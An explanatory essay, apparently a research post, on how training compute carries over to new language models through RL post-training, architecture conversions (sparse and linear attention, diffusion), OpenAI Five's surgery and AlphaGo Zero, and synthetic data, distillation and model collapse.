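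The choice of training problems seems to matter a great deal. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had practised two mathematical skills separately through RL usually failed when a problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such models fail because their training never rewarded combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) supports this explanation with results from larger models. A model with 30 billion weights scored 58% on problems made of three linked parts after RL on ordinary problems, and 78% after RL that included two-part problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found similar transfer in Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. RL-trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had met in training, and puzzles that needed new forms of solution, although some lopsided forms remained hard.

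RL may still fail to find a method that earlier training left out entirely. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned some models only on solutions that work forwards and others only on ones that work backwards. RL extended each model's method to longer problems, but accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forward models and 50% for the backward ones. Models trained on both methods learned through RL which one suited each problem, and did better.

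### Tests from 2026

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that RL can teach a model new skills, because the researchers controlled everything their small model saw in pretraining. The model learned to rewrite strings one rule at a time, for example by replacing "dff" with "b". Many of the RL problems needed more single steps than would fit into the 256 tokens the model could write, so it had to merge several steps into one to solve them. The pretrained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

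The merged steps began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of RL and overtook single steps at around 12,500. In a much shorter run, RL would have seemed only to sharpen what the pretrained model could already do.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After RL, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve one step at a time within the token limit, given up to 16 attempts at each. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. It did solve 39 of 40 circuits when the single steps fit within the limit, so with a higher limit it might have solved many of the longer ones too. RL taught the model new shortcuts, but it may not have taught it to solve problems that the starting model couldn't have solved at any length.

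The shortcuts also depended on pretraining. When the small model's pretraining data rarely contained several simplifying steps in a row, RL produced few shortcuts, even if the data had just as many of those steps overall.

On ordinary mathematics, the newer results resemble the old ones. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran standard RL on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and pass@256 fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points. To help with problems on which every attempt failed, the researchers then added three rounds of fine-tuning, each followed by RL. Each round used a teacher's solutions to just 20 problems at the edge of a model's ability. This raised pass@256 to 9.8 points above the base models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school problems that a model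 with 1.5 billion weights got right only after RL. When given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. However, the paper also finds that longer RL modestly improved reasoning.

Agents that use tools might benefit more from RL, because a second search often depends on what the first one found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a 7-billion-weight model on 100 questions that need two linked searches. With 64 attempts at each question, the base model solved 77 and the RL-trained model 81. They present this as clear evidence of new ability, but the models differed on only six questions, with the RL-trained model solving five and the base model one. If each of those six had been equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time.

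The strongest model in these tests is Cursor's Composer 2, whose base model has about a trillion weights. Its average and best-of-several scores both rose during RL. Cursor never trained on the same problem twice and moved towards harder problems during training, so its RL was more likely to teach the model something new than repeated training on the same 2,000 problems. But RL also raised pass@k at small *k* in Yue and colleagues' experiments, so Cursor's result is evidence against pure sharpening only if the number of attempts was large.

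These tests suggest that short RL runs on problems the base model can sometimes solve mostly sharpen existing skills, while longer runs on problems that require new combinations of skills can add new ones. RL could then replace some of the pretraining a model would need to learn each combination from examples, but probably not the pretraining that teaches the skills being combined. I hold this view only tentatively for frontier models, because most of the tests that directly measured a base model's limits used models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

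### Ceilings

Gains from a fixed RL recipe eventually run out. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how, and found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ)

*R* is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held out from training, *R*₀ is that share before RL, and *C* is the RL compute. *A* is the ceiling that *R* approaches, *M* is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 31%, its ceiling is 61%, and *B* is 2, it reaches 46% when *C* equals *M*, 55% with twice that compute, and 60.7% with ten times. More RL with the same recipe can then add at most 0.3 percentage points.

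The curve predicts later scores within a run well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training a model with 8 billion weights, and it closely matched the scores up to 100,000 chip-hours.

The performance ceiling in RL depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Larger batches of problems and a different training objective also raised it, while changes such as how the algorithm scales rewards mostly affected how quickly the model reached it. A plateau in RL therefore doesn't show that the base model can't improve further, because a better recipe might reach a higher ceiling from the same weights.

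A better pretrained model also seems to raise the ceiling, but nobody has measured the effect well. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-weight model and surpassed its performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The two models differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining. The ceilings that Shen and colleagues estimated for their smallest chess models come closer to isolating it, but they are extrapolations. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to develop a scaling law that covers both pretraining and RL.

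### Longer reasoning at run time

Khatri and colleagues also raised the ceiling by letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000. That gain adds to the compute needed after training, because the model needs the extra tokens every time somebody uses it.

Toby Ord estimates that most of the improvement in early reasoning models came from longer outputs. In one example, RL gave a small but noticeable boost at a fixed output length, but it helped much more by letting the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Ord also estimates, from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times as much run-time compute. On AIME, 100 times as much run-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore gained roughly half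 as much per tenfold increase in compute and would need twice as many tenfold increases to achieve the same gain.

Epoch AI agrees that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but puts little weight on the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and each chart has only a few points. Better RL methods could also change the ratio. Epoch AI notes that Khatri and colleagues' recipe gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as an older algorithm did, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

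Epoch AI also points out that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of run-time compute. This makes it hard to separate the effect of RL from the effect of longer outputs. The extra tokens may appear to account for most of the gain, but they might not have helped without RL.

Longer outputs move part of the compute requirement from training to use. A 1,000-token answer from Olmo 3 takes 6.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, so generating about 17 billion of them would take as much compute as pretraining the model. At 30,000 tokens per answer, about 570 million answers would use that much compute.

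The cost of using a model may be high only at first. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost about a third as much in total, despite a higher price per token. If prices fell tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 when AI could first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models and so exaggerate the trend.

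Forecasters therefore can't tie an ability to a single amount of training compute. A developer might reach it early with a smaller training run and very long outputs, or later with more training and answers that take less compute. Run-time compute also carries over less readily than training compute, because the next model benefits from it only if the developer saves the outputs and trains on them.

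## Experiments that move old weights into new architectures or start again

New training stages can reuse a pretrained model because they don't change its architecture. Developers have also moved trained weights into quite different architectures, although a reset seems more likely there because training fits each weight to all the others in one particular arrangement. These transfers often needed less than a tenth of the original training, but usually lost some quality.

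Almost all large language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. An attention layer passes information to each token from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. Most recent conversions replace one kind of layer, or change the order in which the model generates tokens, and keep the remaining weights.

### Fitting old weights into a new network

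Enlarging a network is the easiest case because the larger network can start with exactly the same outputs as the smaller one. Suppose one unit in a layer outputs 3 and the next layer multiplies this by a weight of 4, so the unit contributes 12. A developer can add a copy of the unit and give each copy a weight of 2. Together, the copies contribute 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 12, so the network's output stays the same until further training makes the copies differ.

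A developer can also turn a dense network into a mixture of experts by making several copies of each feed-forward layer to serve as the experts. The developer then adds a router, a small set of new weights that chooses which experts process each token. The router starts out random, but this does little harm while the experts are identical. As training continues, the experts receive different tokens and begin to specialise. *Sparse Upcycling*, the 2022 paper on this method, reports that models converted with about half of the dense network's original compute outperformed mixtures of experts trained from scratch with all of it. To match the converted model, a newcomer would thus have needed more than the full original compute, while the dense network's owner added about half, so more than half of the old compute carried over.

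Replacing a part is harder because some of the new part's weights have no counterpart in the old one. Developers usually first train the new part to imitate the old one, then train the whole network.

### Sparse and linear attention

For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values, giving more weight to closer matches. The 100,000th token of a text therefore needs about 100,000 comparisons, and doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the total.

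DeepSeek reduced this work by adding an indexer, a small component that quickly scores the earlier tokens so that the main attention considers only the 2,048 with the highest scores. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company first froze the existing weights and trained the indexer alone, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which tokens the old attention relied on. It then turned on the token selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens, equal to about 6% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain V3. The converted model did about as well as its predecessor on standard benchmarks and in users' comparisons of answers, and scored four points higher on a long-text test.

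Adding sparse attention probably needed much less training than DeepSeek used. Z.ai added the same mechanism to its own model with a similar warm-up and then 20 billion tokens of training, one forty-seventh of DeepSeek's total. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that this was enough to match the original model.

Linear attention is a bigger change. It replaces the growing store of past keys and values with a summary of fixed size, *S*, which the layer updates at each token:

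*S*ₜ = *F*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜᵀ*v*ₜ

Here *k* and *v* are the new token's key and value, and *F* controls how quickly older information fades. The layer multiplies the token's query by *S* to get its output. This takes the same amount of computation per token however long the text is, but *S* is a fixed-size summary and can't hold everything. Since the layer still uses queries, keys and values, it can start from the old attention layer's weights.

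Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, converted three Qwen3 models in five steps:

1. Copy each attention layer's weights into a new linear layer, and give the layer's extra parts standard starting values.
2. Train each linear layer separately to reproduce the outputs of the attention layer it came from.
3. Swap in the linear layers one at a time and measure how much worse the model gets at finding facts in a text. Keep the old attention in the quarter of layers where it matters most for this.
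4. Train the assembled network on 1 billion tokens to match the original model's output probabilities.
5. Train it on another billion tokens with longer texts.

The whole process took 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the original pretraining data. The table gives scores for the smallest model and for a version that kept no attention layers.

| Model | Common-sense tasks | Finding a fact in 8,000 tokens | Finding a fact in 128,000 tokens |
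|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.5 | 99.7 | 38.6 |
| Converted, a quarter of attention layers kept | 55.9 | 94.9 | 79.9 |
| Converted, no attention layers kept | 56.0 | 64.1 | 0.0 |

Removing all the attention layers does no apparent harm on the common-sense tasks, but the fact-finding tests show that the model has lost an ability its predecessor had. The measured loss from a conversion therefore depends heavily on which tests its developers use. Chen and colleagues also warn that their process may weaken instruction following, because it trains only on pretraining text. They say that converted hybrids typically do worse than hybrids trained from scratch. Small networks of their own design, trained from scratch, performed even better on long texts than the converted ones did.

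The training needed for a conversion also depends on the method. The earlier methods that Chen and colleagues list used between 7 billion and 400 billion tokens. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) points out that copying the attention weights does not set the parts that control how the summary fades and what enters it, so much of a converted model's training goes into correcting poor initial values. Setting these parts from statistics of the old attention reduced the tokens needed by a factor of 4.9 to 9.2.

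### From next-token prediction to diffusion

A diffusion language model learns to predict the original tokens in text where some have been hidden or replaced with random ones. To write, it starts from a block of hidden or random tokens and improves many of them at once over several passes, which can be much faster than writing one token at a time. It can use the same transformer as a next-token model, except that each token in a block can use information from later tokens as well as earlier ones.

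Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, used this similarity by treating a next-token model as a diffusion model with a block size of one. They widened the blocks in stages to 4,096 tokens, trained the model at length, then shrank the blocks again to make text generation efficient. Across 47 benchmarks, their converted model with 16 billion weights averaged 64.3, compared with 65.8 for the related next-token model. The version with 100 billion weights averaged 73.2, compared with 72.2 for its next-token counterpart. The converted models went through their own post-training, so the larger one's small lead doesn't show that diffusion itself helped.

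Google DeepMind's conversion of Gemma 4, a mixture of experts with 25 billion weights, gives a clearer view of what is lost. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) puts the training at less than 10% of the original model's tokens. The team started from the final version of Gemma 4, so the new model inherited its post-training as well as its pretraining. At first it couldn't repair text at all. Its direct answers became good after a moderate amount of fine-tuning, but long reasoning took much more, because the model kept falling into repetition. The finished model can still write from left to right, which allows a comparison of two ways of using the same converted weights:

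| | Gemma 4, left to right | Converted, left to right | Converted, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Average tokens per answer | 7,207 | 5,184 | 4,001 |
| Tokens per second | 303 | 204 | 1,479 |

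On AIME, the converted model loses 19 points when it generates text by diffusion but only 4 when it generates from left to right. Most of what Gemma 4 had learned therefore seems to have survived in the weights, and much of the loss comes from producing many tokens at once. Shorter answers probably contribute too, because the conversion rewarded fast, confident writing and the model lost some of the benefit of long reasoning.

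Several groups have compared reusing old weights with training from scratch. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model with 3 billion weights both ways. The version that started from a next-token model pretrained on a trillion tokens learned faster and finished with a lower loss, even though the researchers had to initialize its diffusion embeddings (the numbers that represent each token during diffusion) randomly. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) reports that a small converted model reached a given level of prediction quality in 24 chip-hours, compared with 480 for a diffusion model trained from scratch. That comparison overstates the advantage of conversion, because it leaves out the next-token model's pretraining and because the from-scratch model was less than a third of the size. The converted model also predicted text considerably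 worse than a next-token model fine-tuned on the same data.

More next-token training can also improve a model that is later converted to diffusion. In *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026) gave a model another trillion tokens of next-token training before converting it with 25 billion tokens. The extra training raised the model's average score on mathematics and programming tests by 5.7 points when it wrote by diffusion. Continuing next-token training during the conversion added another 7.5 points. Fu and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction teaches the natural order of language, whereas diffusion training devotes effort to orders that seldom matter. They didn't test whether a trillion tokens of diffusion training would have helped as much.

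### The compute needed to start a diffusion model from scratch

In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to find out how much more compute a diffusion model needs than a next-token model to predict text equally well. An earlier, widely quoted estimate was 16 times as much.

Part of that gap came from how researchers scored the models. The usual score assumes that a diffusion model fills in tokens in random order, but in practice it fills in the ones it is most confident about first. Scoring the same models in the order they use lowered the ratio from 17.8 to 12.8. Changing the architecture and generating text in blocks of 32 tokens reduced it to 7.8, and using blocks of four tokens reduced it to 3.0. But shorter blocks make the model more like a next-token model and lose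 some of the speed that makes diffusion attractive.

These ratios suggest that a newcomer who wants a diffusion model would use less compute by pretraining a next-token model and converting it. If pretraining takes 1 unit of compute, a conversion with 10% as many tokens adds perhaps 0.2, since block diffusion can take about twice as much compute per token. Training a diffusion model directly to the original model's level would take between 3.0 and 12.8 units. Conversion is then the newcomer's best option, so *N* = *I* + *A* and the old compute carries over in full.

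The drop in quality weakens this result, because direct training only has to match the converted model. With blocks of 32 tokens, direct training would take less than 1.2 units if the converted model were no better than a next-token model trained with about 15% of the original compute (1.2 ÷ 7.8). Loss changes slowly with compute. In the law that Wang and colleagues fitted to next-token models, loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.0618), where *C* is training compute, so halving the compute raises the loss by only 4.4%, and cutting it to 15% raises the loss by about 12%. A conversion that barely lowers benchmark scores could therefore waste a large part of the compute it inherits. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives benchmark scores, which don't translate directly into loss.

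The ratios also come from models trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, about 11,000 times less compute than Olmo 3 used. Extending the fitted lines to 10²⁴ FLOP would reduce the ratio of 12.8 to about 7, but a small error in the slopes would change this estimate considerably. There is little evidence from larger diffusion models trained from scratch. *Dream 7B* (2025) describes one of them, the 8-billion-weight LLaDA, as competitive with Meta's Llama 3 8B. Bie and colleagues say that such models generally still trail the best next-token models. They attribute this largely to less training data and less mature software, which more investment could fix.

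Even when the weights carry over, developers have to rework some of their post-training methods. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes that standard reinforcement learning needs the probability of the answer a model produced, which is impractical to compute exactly for a diffusion model. Bie and colleagues had to approximate this probability when they used preference training.

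### OpenAI Five's surgery and Rerun

OpenAI's Dota 2 project of 2018 and 2019 included a matching run trained from scratch for comparison, which most conversions of old weights lack. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it normally trained each major revision from scratch, but this agent's network and the game changed too often for that. The team switched to a new version of the game eight days before the match against the world champions, which left no time to train a new agent.

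Surgery was meant to let training continue without disruption, so wherever possible the new network had to give every action the same probability as the old one in every situation. The match could be exact when the team enlarged a layer or added an input. A new input, for instance, could start with weights of zero so that it had no effect at first. Other changes allowed only an approximate match, and Berner and colleagues mention many failed attempts besides the roughly twenty that worked. In one case, the network used a single output to choose both where a character should move and where it should place a ward, an item that reveals part of the map. The agent placed wards badly, so the team replaced the output with two identical copies that could then learn separately.

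OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Rerun, the agent trained from scratch at the end, needed two months and a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute to win more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Matching OpenAI Five would have taken even less, and Rerun was still improving when the team stopped training it.

The first run took so much more compute because OpenAI Five spent much of its training on earlier versions of the game, with settings the team later improved, and some of what it learned then was of little use by the end. The inherited compute in a finished system can therefore be several times what a fresh start needs. OpenAI Five's total of 6.7 × 10²² FLOP was at least five times the compute required for this level of play.

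Surgery still made sense during the project, since the team made changes every week or two and training from scratch took two months. It probably saved less than the team's estimate of thirty months, because the team would have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery when the task and training setup are settled from the start.

The same reasoning applies to language models. As long as architectures change often and pretraining takes months, converting an existing model is an efficient way to try a new design. Once a design is known to work well, a developer with enough compute may do better to train it from scratch, as Chen and colleagues' remark about hybrids suggests. Diffusion may be an exception, because the old objective appears to be a more efficient way to learn language than diffusion is.

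### R1-Zero and AlphaGo Zero

Despite their similar names, DeepSeek's R1-Zero discarded far less earlier training than DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. R1-Zero started from the weights of a base model pretrained to imitate trillions of tokens of text. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reasoning RL, which used about 4% as much compute as the pretraining. R1-Zero is therefore evidence that RL can work without example answers once a model has been pretrained, but it doesn't show whether RL can work without pretraining.

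AlphaGo Zero made a clean break from the original AlphaGo's weights, and this produced a stronger system. The original, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves in human games and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, published a year later, started from random weights and did not imitate human games. At each turn, its network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search program used this output to look several moves ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network had suggested. Training then taught the network to suggest the moves the search chose and to predict who would win, and the improved network made the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

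Go has several features that make this possible. The rules fit into a short program, so a computer can play millions of games without human help. Every game ends with a winner the program can identify, even when both players move at random, so the network has something to learn from at the start. Dota 2 was less convenient. OpenAI Five also learned from self-play without human games, but people who knew the game had to choose extra rewards for things like collecting resources, which Berner and colleagues report were important for success.

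General language tasks lack most of these features. No short program can decide whether a letter of condolence is tactful or a summary is fair. Developers can train a reward model to judge such things, but it normally starts from a pretrained language model, so training still depends on imitation. A network with random weights would also almost never produce a readable sentence, so it would rarely earn a reward to learn from. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go because software can check many of the answers, but developers must still supply problems easy enough for an untrained model to solve by chance.

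A deeper obstacle is that language depends on convention. A program can discover that a Go move is strong by playing it out, but it can't learn from self-play that English speakers call a certain animal a dog, or when a particular treaty was signed. Two agents rewarded for cooperating might develop an efficient code, but nothing would make it resemble English. A general assistant has to get this information from people or their writing, and predicting text is the most efficient known way to absorb it in bulk.

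This argument doesn't show that a system needs as much pretraining as today's models receive. Perhaps it could learn the conventions from a fairly small amount of text and most of its reasoning from experience. Nobody seems to have tested this for a general assistant at large scale.

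## Synthetic data as a way for past compute to carry over

A successor to today's language models may be too different to use their weights, but it could still learn from text they generated. Developers can therefore keep some of what the old network learned even if they discard the network itself.

### From one model's output to another's weights

To make synthetic data, developers usually start with a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or web pages. An existing model answers or rewrites them, and a program or a second model removes the bad results. The developers then train a new model on the rest, often mixed with text written by people.

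Only text passes from the old model to the new one, so the new one can have any architecture that can learn from text. DeepSeek used R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, to produce 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned six much smaller dense models from the Qwen and Llama families on them. DeepSeek could not have copied R1's weights into these models because their sizes and architectures were different.

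Some forms of distillation also pass on the teacher's probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", a text gives only "Canberra", but the teacher's probabilities also show that "Sydney" is a more likely mistake than "purple". *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studies this form of distillation. Training on the probabilities gives the student more information per token, but the two models normally have to share a vocabulary, so the method remains usable after fewer changes of design.

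An older model can also help a new one without writing any of its training data. FineWeb-Edu is a widely used collection of web pages chosen for their educational quality. The quality scores derive from a Llama model with 70 billion weights, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). A new model trained on the highest-scoring pages may learn only from human writing, but it still benefits from Llama's training compute through the choice of pages.

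### The compute behind a trillion tokens

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active weight. Generating a trillion tokens therefore takes 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 7.4 × 10²² FLOP. Pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, at 6 FLOP per active weight per token, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a trillion tokens adds roughly 2% to that pretraining compute.

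Rewriting takes about twice as much because the model must also read the original. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, estimate the total compute for a new model as

*C* = 6*ND* + 4*N*ᵣ*RD*

Here *N* is the number of weights in the new model, *D* is the number of training tokens, *N*ᵣ is the number of weights in the rewriter, and *R* is the share of the tokens that are rewrites. If every token is a rewrite and the two models are the same size, rewriting adds two-thirds to the training compute. If the rewriter is a tenth the size of the new model, rewriting adds about 7%.

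Small rewriters often do well enough. Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens to compare methods, using rewriters with between 135 million and 27 billion weights. For a student with 6.2 billion weights, replacing a rewriter of 270 million weights with one of 1 billion raised the average benchmark score from 14.4 to 16.9. A rewriter with 12 billion weights raised it only to 17.1, and the one with 27 billion did slightly worse than the one with 1 billion. Rewriting a trillion tokens with a 1-billion-weight model takes about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.1% of V3's pretraining. More complicated rewriting instructions needed a somewhat larger model.

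In practice, the compute can be much higher, because developers may discard most of what they generate. Chips also sit partly idle during generation, though Roberts and colleagues note that large batches and short texts reduce this.

### Whether to add the teacher's training

A newcomer should count the teacher's training only if it is part of the cheapest route to the new model.

Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary pretraining, using students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. When a teacher already existed, or would serve many students, distillation worked better up to an amount of compute that grew with the student's size. When a developer had to train a teacher for a single student, training the student directly worked better.

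Suppose a teacher takes 10 units of compute to train, distilling a student from it takes 1, and training an equally good student directly takes 3. For one student, direct training uses the least compute for a newcomer, so *N* is 3 and the share of the teacher's compute that carries over is (3 − 1) / 10 = 0.2. For ten students, direct training would take 30 units, but training a teacher and distilling it ten times would take only 20, so *N* is 20 and the share rises to (20 − 10) / 10 = 1. The share that carries over therefore depends on how many models are distilled from the teacher.

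When text is scarce, it can also be worth training a teacher model first. Roberts and colleagues pretrained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text, had it rewrite that text, and then trained a new model of the same size on a mix of the originals and the rewrites. When they trained only on the originals, repeated, models with 3 billion weights got worse after about three passes. The best mixes beat the best result from repetition at all four model sizes they tried.

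Pretraining the rewriter took one pass over the text, and the largest runs in this experiment had a budget equal to 24 passes, so counting that pretraining would add only about 4%. A newcomer with so little text would have good reason to train the rewriter first. Roberts and colleagues did use a little outside help, teaching each rewriter its task with 1,000 documents rewritten by a much stronger model, GLM-5.2.

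### Distillation and RL on the same model

DeepSeek compared two ways of making a reasoning model from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights. One version went through more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming and science problems. The other received only supervised fine-tuning on R1's 800,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved in one attempt, as reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, with R1 for comparison.

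| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Transferring R1's reasoning to the student also took very little compute. R1 used about 8,800 reasoning tokens per problem on a set of recent competition problems. If all 800,000 examples were that long, they would total 7 billion tokens. Generating them would take about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training the student on them once would take about 1.4 × 10²¹. Together that is around 1% of the 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP that DeepSeek's chip-hours imply for R1's RL. If DeepSeek discarded nine in ten of R1's answers, the total would be about 4%.

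Distillation is clearly the better choice for anybody who has access to R1. A newcomer without R1 would first have to pretrain V3 and run the RL, using about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and would then already have a better model than the student. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond current limits of intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

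The advantage varies a great deal. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports averages of 71.6 and 58.5 for DeepSeek's two versions, a gap of 13 points. In a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, a model with 24 billion weights averaged 60.7 after distillation and 58.9 after RL alone. The gap may be smaller because Mistral's teacher was less far ahead of the student, or because its RL worked better. DeepSeek expected that distilling first and then running RL on the student would do better still, but it did not include that combination.

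### Synthetic text in pretraining

Rewritten text can speed up pretraining considerably, though less than the headline figures suggest. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and textbook-style text written from scratch did worse in many areas.

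These speedups don't count the compute used to write the synthetic text. Kang and colleagues' rewriter had 7 billion weights, and many of their comparisons used a student with 1 billion. By Roberts and colleagues' formula, rewriting a third of the data raises the average compute per training token to about 2.6 times what it would otherwise be, so a speedup of 5 to 10 times shrinks to between 2 and 4. For a student with 70 billion weights, the same rewriter would add only about 2% to the compute per token. But Kang and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that larger students benefit less from synthetic text.

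Roberts and colleagues included the compute for rewriting when searching for the best mixture. On a broad collection of texts, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP, partly because rewriting takes less compute relative to training as the student grows. They then trained four models with 22 billion weights on different mixtures, and the one with 32% rewrites did best, as they had predicted. It needed 0.983 bits to encode each byte of unseen text, while the model trained on web text alone needed 1.061.

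About a third of that gain comes from one of the 16 sources in the test, a collection of computer code. The web text contained relatively little code, while the rewriter, SmolLM2-1.7B, had trained on a lot of it, and some of what it learned apparently carried over into the rewrites. A newcomer could probably get much of that benefit by adding human-written code to the training data, so the gain overstates how much of the rewriter's compute a newcomer would have to repeat.

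The gains from adding more synthetic text eventually level off. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) reports that this happened at around 300 billion tokens for synthetic mathematics text.

A few developers have trained models on synthetic text alone. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias, describes SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. SYNTH includes instructions and worked reasoning, so the models trained on it skipped SFT and RL. One of these, with about 600 million weights, came within 0.7 points of Qwen3-0.6B on open-ended tasks and 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests, after training on far fewer tokens. It did much worse on tests of broad knowledge.

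The small number of training tokens doesn't include the compute used to generate the text. Training the 600-million-weight model took about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Pleias used a model with 12 billion weights to write the questions, and if models of that size wrote everything, generating the text would have taken about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, over three times as much. The data may also be less useful in other settings. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, models trained on a 2025 version of SYNTH did worse than those trained on six of the seven other collections. Niklaus and colleagues used different tests and didn't train for as long, which may explain part of the disagreement.

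Developers of large models have nevertheless widely adopted synthetic pretraining data. Niklaus and colleagues list Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and a model from Nvidia among the models that used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), the makers of Kimi and Grok have also put substantial compute into rewritten text, and OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5. *It's All Training* adds MiniMax and newer Kimi models from 2026. Outsiders can't calculate from these descriptions how much compute the new models inherited.

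### Model collapse

If each new model learns only from the previous one's output, knowledge gradually disappears. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare bird, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If none does, neither the next model nor any later one in the chain can learn about it.

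Models trained on data generated by earlier models can degrade over successive generations, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The models lose rare cases first, and later ones may bear little resemblance to the original data. Errors build up because sampling is random and because networks and training methods are imperfect. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each further model on text from the one before. Performance got worse over the generations, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round.

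Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't delete their old data. They trained series of small language models on children's stories, starting each model from scratch. When each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones, the loss rose. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed the same or fell. In similar experiments with image models, however, errors still grew slowly when data accumulated.

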